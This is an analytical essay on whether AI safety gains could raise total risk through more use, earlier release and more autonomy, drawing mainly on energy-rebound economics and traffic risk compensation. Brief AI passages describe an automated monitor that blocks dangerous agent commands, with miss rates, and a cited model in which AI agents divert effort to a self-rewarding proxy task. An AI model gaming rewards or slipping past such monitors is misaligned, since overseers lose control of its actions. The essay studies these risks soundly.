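# Energy Rebound, Risk Compensation and Whether Safer AI Could Raise Total Risk

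## How a safety gain could raise total risk

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when they are better protected. Energy economists study a similar effect called rebound, in which people use more heat, light or travel when machines provide it with less fuel. In both cases, the change in behaviour cancels part of the gain that engineers calculated, and sometimes more than all of it. If developers make AI systems less likely to cause harm in each use, total harm from AI might fall by the same proportion. Or developers might release systems sooner, and users might give them more work and watch them less, which would cancel part of the gain.

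The energy case is easier to quantify. A more fuel-efficient car makes each kilometre cheaper, which gives its owner a reason to drive further. In *The Rebound Effect*, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006) give an example in which a 10 percent fall in the fuel cost of driving leads people to drive 1 percent more. A 10 percent improvement in fuel efficiency then cuts fuel use by about 9 percent, so drivers take back a tenth of the expected saving. The response can be much larger. In a 2007 review, the UK Energy Research Centre used "backfire" for cases where efficiency increases total energy use, a possibility William Stanley Jevons had raised for coal in the nineteenth century.

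In road traffic, lower danger plays the role that lower energy costs play in energy rebound. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) considers airbags that cut the risk of injury in a given crash by 25 percent. Injuries fall by 25 percent only if people drive as they did before. If they speed up, injuries fall by less, which economists also call the Peltzman effect. In a lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund described risk compensation theory as holding that people "use up" the additional safety. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), the traffic researcher Leonard Evans describes an experiment in which drivers in a stationary car chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one, sometimes with full acceleration and sometimes with the engine restricted. Full acceleration gave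 them an extra half second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of it.

### Exposure times hazard

The simplest way to calculate total risk is to multiply exposure, *N*, by hazard per use, *p*. Exposure is how many times people use a technology in some period, and hazard per use is the average harm from each use. Total risk, *N* × *p*, is the harm to expect once everyone has settled into new habits. A safety gain is a fall in *p* while behaviour stays the same.

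Say people use an AI system 1,000 times a month, and every 1,000 uses bring 2 harmful incidents. The developer then halves this hazard. If use stays the same, expected harms fall from 2 to 1 a month. If people use the system more, some of that gain is lost. The offset is the share lost, calculated as the harms from the extra use divided by the harms the improvement would have prevented if use had stayed the same.

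| Uses after the hazard halves | Expected harms | Offset | Elasticity *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1,300 | 1.3 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 100% | 1 |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 150% | 1.32 |

In the bottom row the improvement has backfired, leaving total risk higher than it was at the start. The safety measure still makes each of the 2,500 uses half as dangerous as before, but the number of uses has more than doubled.

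The last column gives the general rule. If *N* varies as *p*⁻ᵉ, total risk varies as *p* × *p*⁻ᵉ = *p*¹⁻ᵉ, where the elasticity *e* is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the hazard falls by one percent. When *e* is below 1, total risk falls by a smaller percentage than the hazard does. When *e* is exactly 1, total risk stays the same. When *e* is above 1, the exponent is negative, so every further cut in the hazard raises total risk. The offset is about *e* for small improvements, but the two differ for a change as large as a halving, which is why an offset of 30 percent corresponds to an elasticity of 0.38.

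Energy economists use the same algebra. In Dimitropoulos and Sorrell's version, the elasticity of energy use with respect to efficiency equals the elasticity of demand for the service minus 1, so backfire again requires a demand elasticity above 1. Evans writes the road-safety version as actual change = (1 + *f*) × the change engineers expect. His *f* is the negative of the offset, and it can also be positive because people sometimes become more careful. He suggests that fastening a seat belt may remind a driver that crashes happen.

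### How AI exposure can grow

A count of uses is a crude measure of exposure because it can miss other kinds of growth. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell split the growth of an energy service into more devices, bigger devices and more use of each device. They point out that most studies of driving count kilometres and so miss the switch to heavier cars. The elasticities of the parts add up. Suppose a 1 percent fall in an AI system's hazard brought 0.4 percent more users, 0.4 percent more tasks per user and 0.3 percent more unchecked actions per task. Each increase alone would offset only part of the safety gain, but together they would raise exposure by about 1.1 percent, which is enough for backfire.

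More users and more tasks are the most visible kind of growth. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 DoNews item relaying Bloomberg, reported that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, up from over 900 million in February. If each user did as much as before, the hazard per use would have had to fall by about a quarter over those months to keep total harm level. The offset includes only the extra use that the safety gain caused, and people also came for better models and new features. Separating these sources of growth is the main difficulty in measuring the offset.

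Releasing a system earlier lengthens the time people are exposed to its risks. A developer that solves a safety problem in March instead of September can release the system in March, which adds six months of use. People outside the company also have six months less to prepare.

Developers can also use a safety gain to build more capable models. Safeguards good enough to make a planned model acceptable may make a stronger one acceptable too, and the stronger one can do more damage when it fails. This is the AI counterpart of the heavier car, and it could happen without any change in the number of uses.

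A safety gain could also lead people to give AI more autonomy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users to approve its actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now reviews actions by default on several subscription plans and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The check therefore let through about 11 percent of the commands, compared with about 86 percent for the testers, which is nearly an eightfold safety gain.

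The same change lets the agent run unattended for hours, and Anthropic reports that users of the new mode at its business customers ship about 25 percent more pull requests (bundles of code changes). If exposure rose by only that much, the offset would be under 4 percent. Exposure probably rose more, because pull requests are a poor count of unchecked actions and the figure leaves out any riskier jobs that users would not have delegated before. Still, the number of dangerous commands would have to grow almost eightfold before the change backfired.

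Users can stop approving each step and still supervise an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a February 2026 summary of an earlier Anthropic study, describes experienced users who let the agent proceed without approval more often but also interrupt it more often.

### When one failure could be catastrophic

Multiplying exposure by hazard works well for harms that are frequent, small and separate, such as a wrong answer or a deleted file, but it is only a first approximation when a single failure could be catastrophic.

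Doubling the number of times a system is used doesn't necessarily double the chance of catastrophe. If each of 1,000 uses carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. With 2,000 uses, the expected number rises to 2, but the chance of at least one rises only to about 86 percent. If the first catastrophe is final, that chance is the figure that matters, though the two figures nearly agree when the risk is small. This calculation assumes that uses fail independently. Copies of one AI model share their flaws, so a serious flaw may cause failures nowhere or in thousands of places at once, and the decision to release the model can matter far more than how often people use it afterwards.

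The hazard per use can also depend on exposure. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which AI agents divert part of their capacity from useful work to a proxy task that rewards them without serving their users. In the model, adding AI capacity increases diversion, which raises the probability of a loss that hits everyone at once. A weaker response would then be enough for backfire. If the hazard per use grew with the square root of exposure, the required elasticity would be two thirds, instead of the 1 required by the simple formula. For ordinary faults, the hazard per use might instead fall as exposure grows, since wide use helps developers find and fix them.

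Severity can change too. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) compares a safety measure to the chalk that gives a rock climber a better grip. With chalk she climbs higher before she falls, and the fall is worse. The argument has three premises: an AI system is becoming steadily more powerful, the first safety failure does more harm if the system is more powerful when it happens, and a given measure is certain to postpone that failure until the system is more powerful. The conclusion is that it is better to leave the measure out. In the terms used above, a measure that halves the chance of a failure but triples its damage raises total risk by half.

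The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are very strong. They exclude the possibility that a measure prevents the fall altogether, or that people use a delay to learn how to stop the climb. The argument does establish the narrower point that a measure that lowers the failure rate may not lower risk if it also changes which failures happen.

### What has to hold for an offset

A safety gain does not automatically lead to extra use. Vrolix reviews two lists of the conditions under which road users adapt. Hedlund's has four: people can see the change, it affects them, they have a motive to respond and they are free to do so. The road-safety researcher Rune Elvik names six factors, including how easily people notice a measure, how large its engineering effect is and whether they had already been adjusting to the danger. Applied to AI, the lists suggest that an offset depends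 on four successive steps. If any one of them fails, the offset does not occur or stays small.

A safety gain changes people's behavior only if they notice it. Drivers feel better brakes within a day, but most don't know that their car doors contain protective beams, and Evans expects almost no response to those. An AI developer sees test results that its users never look at, so the same improvement could lead the developer to release sooner without changing users' habits. People respond to the hazard they perceive, even when it differs from the actual hazard that determines the harm. If users in the earlier example wrongly believed that the hazard had halved and raised their use to 1,300, expected harms would rise from 2 to 2.6.

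Compensation also requires that caution was limiting use beforehand. When engineers widen a narrow road, the drivers who speed up are those who had slowed down for it. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that if a technology is hard to make safe, people may adjust how they use it to the safety achieved, and that they are more likely to do so as the stakes rise. Restraint here means the gap between what a developer does and what it would do if safety were no concern. A developer that already builds and releases as fast as its money, chips and staff allow has no restraint to relax, so better safety lowers total risk by the full amount, at least on the developer's side.

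The person who decides how much to use something must gain from the extra use. Usually they do, and using more is rational because faster driving and more AI assistance have some value. If the same person also bore all the harm, even a backfire could be reasonable. The worry is greater when other people bear the harm, which economists call an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals.

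*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes how this might work with AI agents. Some systems can undo an agent's completed steps when a later one goes wrong. If undoing steps is easy, a developer may let the agent guess what the user wants instead of stopping to ask, because fewer questions make a smoother product. The agent then fails more often, leaving other people to deal with the constant repairs. This argument is based on incentives, not measurements, but it shows how a safety gain could raise total risk when the developer who takes a shortcut doesn't bear the consequences.

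Finally, use has to grow enough. A little extra use offsets some of a safety gain, but backfire occurs only if use more than doubles after the hazard is halved, or grows more than tenfold after a tenfold safety gain. Demand is often met before use grows that much. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound in home heating to shrink quickly once rooms are warmer than about 22°C, and note that poorer households, who start out colder, show larger rebounds. It is hard to say where the comparable limit lies for AI, or whether anyone is close to it. Rules can also hold use down. This is Hedlund's point about freedom, that people whose behaviour is tightly controlled cannot compensate much.

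### Capability side effects and displaced safety work

Safety research can raise risk without anybody becoming less careful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for cases where work meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable. Making models more truthful is one of its examples. In risk compensation, a developer stops holding back from a stronger system that was already within reach, whereas here the safety research itself produces the stronger system. The paper's remedy is for researchers to report safety results and capability side effects together, so that they can show a reduction in total risk.

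Some apparent safety gains are only improvements in performance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of image classifiers, where fewer errors look like more safety but also make automated surveillance work better. For the people under surveillance, *p* may never have fallen, in which case there was no safety gain for changed behaviour to cancel.

Outside safety work can also displace a developer's own, which economists call crowding out. Suppose academics publish a technique that should cut the hazard from 2 harms per 1,000 uses to 1. The developer adopts it but reduces its own testing, and the hazard settles at 1.5. Half the expected benefit is lost, even though use of the system hasn't increased. A minimum standard for testing might prevent this, but a limit on how widely the developer may deploy the system would not.

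## Why efficient machines can increase energy use: Jevons, Khazzoom and Brookes

William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using coal more economically in industry leads to burning more of it. A common answer to worries about Britain's coal supply at the time was that better engines and furnaces would make the coal last, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas". He made an exception for household fires, where he thought most of the coal saved would stay in the ground, but households burned only about a third of the total.

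Jevons treated an industry's coal use as the number of works multiplied by the coal each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, iron producers earn more, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and buyers want more of it. He expected that the additional furnaces would eventually burn more coal than the improvement had saved. Even if that did not happen in the iron trade, he thought cheaper iron would stimulate other trades that burned coal.

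Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". In 1769 an average engine could raise 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal. By 1859 the figure was 54 million, though Jevons put a question mark beside the unit of coal in the later figure. Over the same period, engines spread from mines to factories and ships.

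His best numbers come from Scottish iron, where furnaces began to use heated air, the "hot blast", instead of cold.

| Scottish pig iron | 1830 | 1863 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (tons) | 37,500 | 1,160,000 | 31 times as much |
| Coal per ton of iron (tons) | 7 | 2 | down by 71% |
| Total coal (tons) | 262,500 | 2,320,000 | 8.8 times as much |

Jevons rounded the last figure up to "tenfold". It is harder to tell how much of the increase the hot blast caused. His table shows output nearly doubling between 1820 and 1830, or growing about 6.5 percent a year. If output had kept growing at that rate and the furnaces had still burned seven tons of coal per ton of iron, they would have used about 2.1 million tons of coal in 1863. They actually used 2.3 million, so by this estimate the hot blast raised coal use by about a tenth. If the earlier growth rate had been 6.8 percent, the same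 calculation would show no increase. Extending one decade's growth over the next 33 years is crude, and ironmasters might never have kept up that pace with the old furnaces. Still, the estimated size of the backfire depends almost entirely on what one assumes would have happened without the hot blast.

In *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*, Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2007) point to another difficulty: steam engines improved in several ways at once. The crank and the governor made them better at driving machinery, regardless of any effect on coal consumption. The Bessemer process later saved fuel in steelmaking, but it also produced a metal that could do jobs wrought iron could not. When an invention both saves fuel and makes a technology more useful in other ways, there may be no clear way to tell how much of the later growth in fuel use was due to efficiency.

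Jevons supported his case with a comparison to labour. Sewing machines reduced the labour needed for each garment, yet seamstresses often ended up with more work and better pay. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos find the analogy compelling but note that wages have historically been a much larger part of production costs than energy. The same percentage gain in efficiency therefore lowers prices more when it saves labour than when it saves energy.

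### Khazzoom and the price of the service

Economists mostly left the subject alone for the next century (Borenstein, 2013, *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications*). Interest revived with American appliance standards. A 1978 law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for household appliances (Ruderman, 1988, *Do Appliance Efficiency Standards Really Save Energy?*). In *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, Khazzoom (1980) complained that officials had calculated the expected savings "mechanically", predicting that a 1 percent rise in efficiency would cut energy demand by 1 percent. They had ignored that an efficient appliance is cheaper to run.

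The correction takes a few lines of algebra. Let *S* be the amount of an energy service, such as kilometres driven or hours of cooling, and let *ε* be efficiency, the service obtained from each unit of energy. Energy use is then

*E* = *S* / *ε*

If energy costs *P* per unit, the service costs *P*/*ε* per unit. Suppose people's demand for the service has a constant price elasticity *η*, which is normally negative because people buy less when the price rises. Then *S* varies as (*P*/*ε*)^*η*, and dividing by *ε* gives

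*E* ∝ *P*^*η* × *ε*^−(1 + *η*)

A 1 percent gain in efficiency therefore changes energy use by about −(1 + *η*) percent. With an elasticity of −0.2, it saves about 0.8 percent, and a 10 percent gain saves about 8 percent instead of the 10 percent it would save if usage stayed the same. (The exact figures for a 10 percent gain are 7.3 and 9.1 percent, but increased usage still offsets about a fifth of the saving.) Backfire, in which energy use rises, requires an elasticity below −1.

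The formula covers only this effect, the direct rebound. Khazzoom also expected people to buy more appliances and more of the equipment that goes with them. He concluded that indiscriminate standards would backfire, but selective standards combined with higher energy prices could work.

### When the improvement costs money

Khazzoom's formula treats efficiency as free, but an efficiency standard usually makes the appliance more expensive. Besen and Johnson (1981), in *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances*, replied that a standard that forces people to buy more efficiency than they would choose must raise the combined cost of buying and running the appliance. They concluded that energy use must fall, because people will want less of the service and each unit of it will take less energy. This argument is incomplete. Once a household has paid for an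 air conditioner, only the running cost affects how often it switches the machine on, and the standard lowers that cost, so owners may use their appliances more even while fewer people buy them.

Stoft (1988), in *The Elasticity of Appliance Demand for Energy with Respect to Efficiency*, included the cost of the appliance in the formula and applied it to four gas furnaces from the 1987 Sears catalogue. The result depended on buyers' discount rate, meaning how much less they value future savings than money today. At 10 percent a year, the higher price of efficient furnaces cancelled about half of Khazzoom's rebound. At 30 percent, it cancelled more than all of it. Stoft offered this only as a rough example, but it showed that leaving out the appliance's cost mattered.

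Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, call an efficiency improvement that costs nothing a "zero-cost breakthrough" and one that costs money a "policy-induced improvement". They warn that most estimates of rebound describe zero-cost breakthroughs, even though governments can only require improvements that cost money.

Whether an efficiency improvement is free or required by a costly standard can change the sign of the rebound. In the model in *Costs of energy efficiency mandates can reverse the sign of rebound* (Fullerton and Ta, 2019), a free improvement makes households richer, so they buy more of everything, including things that take energy to make. A stricter standard makes them spend more on appliances, leaving less for other goods. In the cases Fullerton and Ta find most plausible, total rebound from a stricter standard is negative,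 so the policy saves more energy than engineers would predict. They assume that buyers were already choosing the appliances that were best for them. If buyers had been overlooking appliances that would have saved them money, a standard would make them richer, and its effects would be much like those of a free improvement.

Safeguards can also make an AI system slower or more expensive, which reduces the extra use that the lower hazard encourages.

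### The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate

Unlike Khazzoom, who wrote about appliances, the energy economist Len Brookes wrote about whole economies. In *Energy Efficiency and The Greenhouse Effect*, Brookes (1990) responded to a claim that investment in efficiency would limit greenhouse gases far more cheaply than nuclear power. He argued that people had known since Jevons, at least 125 years earlier, that more efficient energy use goes with higher total consumption.

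That statement describes a correlation, and energy use also grows because populations grow, incomes rise and inventors find new uses for electricity. Brookes had reasons for thinking that efficiency was a cause, and Sorrell and Dimitropoulos examine them at length.

His main reason was productivity. Better forms of energy, electricity above all, let firms reorganise their work, and output grew faster than energy use per unit of output fell. But the historical research he relied on, by Sam Schurr, mostly covers the switch to better fuels, and much less of it covers machines that get more work out of the same fuel.

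Brookes also criticized how analysts calculate energy savings. They often estimate how much energy today's economy would need at past levels of efficiency, and count the difference as saved. He objected that today's economy might not exist without the efficiency gains. For example, figures by Fouquet and Pearson that Sorrell and Dimitropoulos reproduce show that lighting in Britain became 1,000 times as efficient between 1800 and 2000, while the light used per person rose 6,566-fold, so energy use per person for lighting rose more than sixfold. At the efficiency of 1800, the same light would have taken 1,000 times as much energy, but nobody would have paid for it, so it makes little sense to call the difference a saving. For the same reason, the sixfold rise cannot by itself prove backfire.

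Another argument was that efficiency lets an economy absorb a rise in energy prices and end up using more energy than it otherwise would. This assumes that demand for useful energy always grows faster than income, and Sorrell and Dimitropoulos found that nobody had updated the study behind that assumption.

Harry Saunders named the idea the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate. In *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, Saunders (1992) stated that if real energy prices stay fixed, gains in energy efficiency "will increase energy consumption above what it would be without these gains". Sorrell and Dimitropoulos think "Jevons-Brookes postulate" would have been more accurate, because Khazzoom's analysis dealt only with direct rebound.

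The postulate is much stronger than the claim that some rebound occurs. It requires rebound to offset more than 100 percent of the expected savings, so a rebound of 30 percent contradicts it. It also allows no exceptions, so it has to hold for loft insulation as well as for steam engines. It compares energy use with what it would have been without the efficiency gains, not with past energy use. A country's consumption could therefore fall every year and the postulate could still be true, if consumption would have fallen faster without the gains. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos found no adequate evidence for a claim this broad, although they suspected that economy-wide rebounds were larger than most analysts assumed.

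### From one household to the whole economy

Responses outside the original use must account for most of the difference between a modest direct rebound and the backfire Brookes had in mind. Borenstein starts his framework with the household and separates two reasons why its behaviour changes.

Suppose a household spends $1,000 a year on petrol, and a more efficient car would cover the same distance for $800. Each kilometre becomes cheaper relative to other goods, so the household drives more and buys less of something else, which is called the substitution effect. The household also has $200 more to spend, minus the extra yearly cost of the better car, and it may spend some of that on more driving, which is called the income effect. If the better car costs exactly $200 a year more, there is no income effect, but the substitution effect remains because each kilometre is still cheaper.

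To pay for the additional driving, the household also gives up something that takes energy to produce. Borenstein observes that most discussions do not subtract this energy. If what the household gives up uses more energy per dollar than driving does, subtracting its energy can make the direct rebound negative.

Re-spending is the part of the income effect spent on other goods. Suppose the better car costs $50 a year, the household spends the remaining $150 of its savings on other things, and those things take a tenth as much energy per dollar as petrol. They use as much energy as $15 worth of petrol, or 7.5 percent of the expected saving. Borenstein notes that researchers often use the example of a household that spends its savings on a flight to an exotic place, but he found no argument in the literature for why extra income should go to goods that take more energy than average.

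The next effect works through energy prices. When enough people save energy, its price falls, which gives everyone else, including people in other countries, a reason to use more. The size of this effect depends on producers. If they will supply any amount at the same price, there is no effect. If the elasticity of supply is 0.6 and that of demand is −0.3, the lower price increases energy use enough to cancel a third of the original saving. Saunders's postulate excludes this effect by holding energy prices fixed.

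Firms, like households, respond to efficiency gains. More efficient furnaces make steel cheaper, which lowers the price of cars and increases sales. Goods that take a lot of energy to make fall most in price, so buyers shift towards them. For most products the effect is small, because energy is a small part of the cost. If energy makes up 5 percent of a product's cost, using 10 percent less of it lowers the total cost by half a percent.

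Innovation can make the response much larger. Aluminium was an expensive decorative metal until a new smelting process arrived in 1887 and cut its price by more than half in three years. Smelters have since reduced the electricity needed for a kilogram from about 50 kilowatt-hours to about 13, while demand for both the metal and the electricity to smelt it has kept growing. Other inventions contributed, so, as with the steam engine, it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from efficiency. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos suggest that backfire is most likely with technologies used throughout the economy, such as steam engines, railways and computers, especially while they are still new and spreading. They think it is least likely with something like insulation, which does little besides save heat. By this test, AI looks more like the steam engine than like insulation, though much of the growth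 in its use would have causes other than safety.

Efficiency gains can also slow further gains, since firms that spend little on energy have less reason to look for more savings. In a growth model, Casey (2019) finds that policy cannot reduce long-run energy use without raising energy prices, so efficiency mandates and research subsidies have limited potential on their own.

Adding up separate estimates for all these channels would probably overstate the total. Gillingham and colleagues point out that some estimates already include more than one channel, and that some channels offset each other.

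### How easily energy replaces labour and capital

Saunders put the postulate into the standard theory of economic growth, where firms produce output from capital, labour and energy. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Energy Rebound Battle* explains that his results depended on how easily firms could substitute energy for the other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage by which firms increase their use of energy relative to other inputs when its relative price falls by 1 percent.

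The calculation resembles the one for households. If technology makes each unit of energy do *τ* times as much work, the work costs *P*/*τ* per unit. When *σ* is constant, firms buy an amount of work per unit of output that varies as (*P*/*τ*)^−*σ*. Dividing by *τ* gives the energy used per unit of output *Y*:

*E*/*Y* ∝ *P*^−*σ* × *τ*^(*σ* − 1)

The elasticity of substitution replaces the household's price elasticity. The table shows the effect of a 10 percent efficiency gain at a fixed energy price, before counting any growth in output.

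| Elasticity of substitution *σ* | Change in energy per unit of output | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.1% | 0% |
| 0.2 | −7.3% | 19% |
| 0.5 | −4.7% | 49% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | +4.9% | 154% |

When *σ* is 0, firms need a fixed amount of work for each unit of output, however cheap that work becomes, so they keep the whole energy saving. The row for *σ* = 1 is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists use widely because it is easy to work with. It assumes that firms always spend the same share of their revenue on energy, so at a fixed energy price their energy use rises in proportion to output. Greater efficiency makes the economy more productive, so output grows and energy use always ends up higher than before, which is backfire.

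The Cobb-Douglas backfire is usually small, however. If energy makes up 5 percent of costs, a 10 percent efficiency gain initially raises output, and therefore energy use, by about half a percent. The increase grows somewhat as firms invest part of the extra output in new capital.

A Cobb-Douglas model therefore cannot test the postulate, because choosing that formula determines the answer in advance. Saunders lists the form of the production function as one determinant of rebound, and he was careful not to present his results as proof. A critic objected that firms want the services of energy, not energy itself. Saunders (2000), in *Does Predicted Rebound Depend on Distinguishing Between Energy and Energy Services?*, answered that his results stayed the same when he modelled those services separately. His argument is weaker on the value of *σ*. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos describe the measurements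 as confusing and contradictory, and they add that the growth model assumes technology is free, markets are fully competitive and everyone has a job.

The choice of formula also affects policy. Casey compares Cobb-Douglas with a "putty-clay" model, in which firms can choose how much energy a machine will need before they build it but not afterwards. In the Cobb-Douglas model, meeting climate goals would require energy prices in 2055 to be 136 percent higher than without intervention. Meeting the same goals in the putty-clay model would require them to be 273 percent higher. Low substitutability thus limits rebound in the short run, but it also makes people slower to cut energy use when prices rise.

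Saunders also found that gains in the productivity of labour or capital increase energy use. A new machine that saves both labour and energy may therefore raise total energy use even if its energy savings alone would have reduced it.

### When extra use is a loss

Gillingham and colleagues argue that when people choose to use more of a service because it has become cheaper, their choice shows that they are better off. In their view, rebound makes society worse off only when the extra use harms other people more than it benefits the users, and governments should try to maximize welfare rather than minimize energy use.

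Users' gain from additional use can be smaller than the harm it does to others. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 kilometres a year, the cost falls from 10 cents a kilometre to 8, and she drives 400 kilometres more. She would not drive those extra kilometres at 10 cents but does at 8, so they are worth about 9 cents each to her on average. Her net gain is about 1 cent on each, or $4 in total. If each kilometre also imposes 3 cents of congestion and crash risk on other people, the extra driving costs them $12, for a net loss of $8.

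The improvement still looks very good overall, because she also saves $200 on the kilometres she was driving anyway. The harm to others from the rebound would have to exceed 51 cents a kilometre to cancel her entire gain. A government should compare the harm with 1 cent when deciding whether to discourage the extra driving, for instance with a tax, and with 51 cents when deciding whether to welcome the more efficient car at all.

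## How large energy rebounds have been

Measured energy rebounds run from about 6 percent, for washing machines in a Kansas farming town, to about 100 percent, for the whole American economy. Much of the spread comes from which effects researchers count and for how long. Studies of appliances and cars mostly capture the direct rebound, while studies of whole economies also try to include re-spending, energy prices and growth. The narrower studies are more reliable because researchers can watch the same people before and after an improvement.

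### Washers, refrigerators and air conditioners

Families that do more laundry have more reason to buy an efficient washer, so comparing owners of efficient washers with other households overstates the rebound. *Durable goods and residential demand for energy and water* (Davis, 2008) avoids this problem by using records from a 1997 field trial in Bern, Kansas, a town of about 200 people. The organisers gave every participating household the same efficient washer. The 95 households in Davis's sample weighed and logged their laundry for seven weeks with their old machines and three months with the new ones.

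The new washers used 48 percent less energy per load, and the households washed 5.6 percent more clothes. After adjusting for the weather and other factors, Davis estimated a price elasticity of −0.06, which means about 6 percent of the saving was lost to extra washing. Even that estimate may be too high. The households still ran 1.35 loads a day but put more into each one. Gillingham and colleagues point out that the new machines were larger and gentler on clothes, so some of the extra washing may not have been caused by lower running costs.

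The trial was short, and 73 of the 171 households in the water district did not take part. It also concerned washing, a chore that takes time, and Davis argues that energy costs have little influence on time-consuming household services.

A much bigger test began in Mexico in 2009, when the government started paying households to replace refrigerators and air conditioners that were at least ten years old. Recyclers destroyed the old machines. In *Cash for Coolers*, Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2012) obtained two years of electricity bills for some 26 million households, nearly a million of which had taken part. They compared the change in each participant's electricity use with the change at a nearby home, often next door, that had not joined the programme.

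New refrigerators saved 132 kilowatt-hours a year, about a quarter of the 481 that the World Bank had predicted. New air conditioners were supposed to save 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year, but households that got them used about 80 more than before, with almost all the increase in the summer. The final version of the study, Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014), also found that replacing a refrigerator cut a household's electricity use, by 8 percent, and that replacing an air conditioner raised it.

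Most people leave a refrigerator plugged in all day and night, so they can hardly use it more. But they can run an air conditioner for an extra hour or set it a few degrees cooler, and many Mexican households had been getting by with fans, open windows and lighter clothes.

Davis and colleagues thought the increase from the air conditioners more likely had several causes than that it was simply backfire. They estimated that room air conditioners had become 13 percent more efficient in ten years. For heavier use alone to turn that improvement into the observed increase, households would have had to run them 26 percent more, which implies a price elasticity of about −2. An earlier American study had found −0.27. Some of the old machines probably worked badly or not at all, despite the programme's rules, and the new ones were often bigger, quieter and easier to use.

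The refrigerator results call for the same caution. Three quarters of the predicted saving never appeared, but extra use can explain hardly any of the shortfall. Some of it came from larger models and features such as ice dispensers in the door, which alone add about 80 kilowatt-hours a year. The forecasters had also expected people to trade in older, less efficient refrigerators than they did. Comparing only the forecast with the outcome cannot show whether people changed their behaviour or the engineers overestimated the saving.

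### Driving

Economists have studied driving more than any other energy service. Small and Van Dender (2006), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, used data for US states from 1966 to 2001. They jointly estimated how far people drove, how many vehicles they owned and how efficient the vehicles were, because each affects the others. Someone with a long commute may buy an efficient car for that reason, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the long distance to the car's efficiency.

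They found a rebound of 4.5 percent in the short run and 22.2 percent in the long run. People can skip a trip this week, but it takes them years to change cars, jobs or homes. The gap is about what we would expect if four fifths of each year's response carried over into the next. In that case, half the long-run rebound would occur within about three years and nine tenths within about ten.

The long-run figure is less certain than the short-run one because it depends on how researchers model habit. Small and Van Dender describe two conflicting estimates from national data. David Greene estimated a rebound of about 13 percent and found no difference between the short and long run. Another economist, Jones, added one year to the same data, used a model in which last year's driving influences this year's, and got 11 percent in the short run and 31 percent in the long run. Both models fitted the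 data acceptably. For this reason, Gillingham and colleagues put more trust in short-run and medium-run estimates.

Small and Van Dender also found that the rebound had shrunk. At the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001, their estimates fell to 2.2 percent in the short run and 10.7 percent in the long run. Part of their explanation is that the value of drivers' time rises with income, so fuel becomes a smaller share of the total cost of a trip and cheaper fuel has less effect on how much people drive. They calculated that if fuel had been 58 percent more expensive, the long-run rebound would have been 15.3 percent.

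Fuel prices did rise in the following decade. Hymel and Small (2014) returned to the question because turmoil in energy markets had cast doubt on whether the earlier estimates were stable. Small and his co-authors put the rebound at 18 percent for 2000 to 2009, according to *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, so it does not seem to have kept falling. *The rebound effect in road transport*, a meta-analysis of 1,120 estimates from 74 studies, gives an average rebound of 10 to 12 percent in the short run and 26 to 29 percent in the long run, though individual estimates vary a lot.

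Many of these estimates come from measuring how people respond to fuel prices and assuming they would respond to efficiency in the same way. Researchers do this because prices change often and efficiency changes slowly. Greene found that fuel prices clearly affected driving in American data up to 2007, but he found no direct effect of fuel efficiency. One possible reason is that drivers see the price every time they fill up. Other studies that Gillingham and colleagues reviewed found equal responses, or a stronger response to efficiency, so the assumption could make the estimates too high or too low.

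*Vehicle Miles (Not) Traveled* studied household driving in Texas using the 2009 American "Cash for Clunkers" programme, which offered $3,500 or $4,500 towards a more efficient new car to owners who scrapped one that did 18 miles per gallon or less. As VoxEU's *Fuel economy requirements and household driving* explains, eligibility was almost random for households near the cut-off. A household whose old car did 18 miles per gallon is probably much like one whose car did 19, but only the first could get the rebate. The paper concluded that fuel economy requirements do not increase household driving. However, such a policy can change the kind of car people buy as well as their fuel bills. If the more efficient car is also smaller or less pleasant to drive, its owner has a reason to drive less, which could hide a rebound from cheaper driving.

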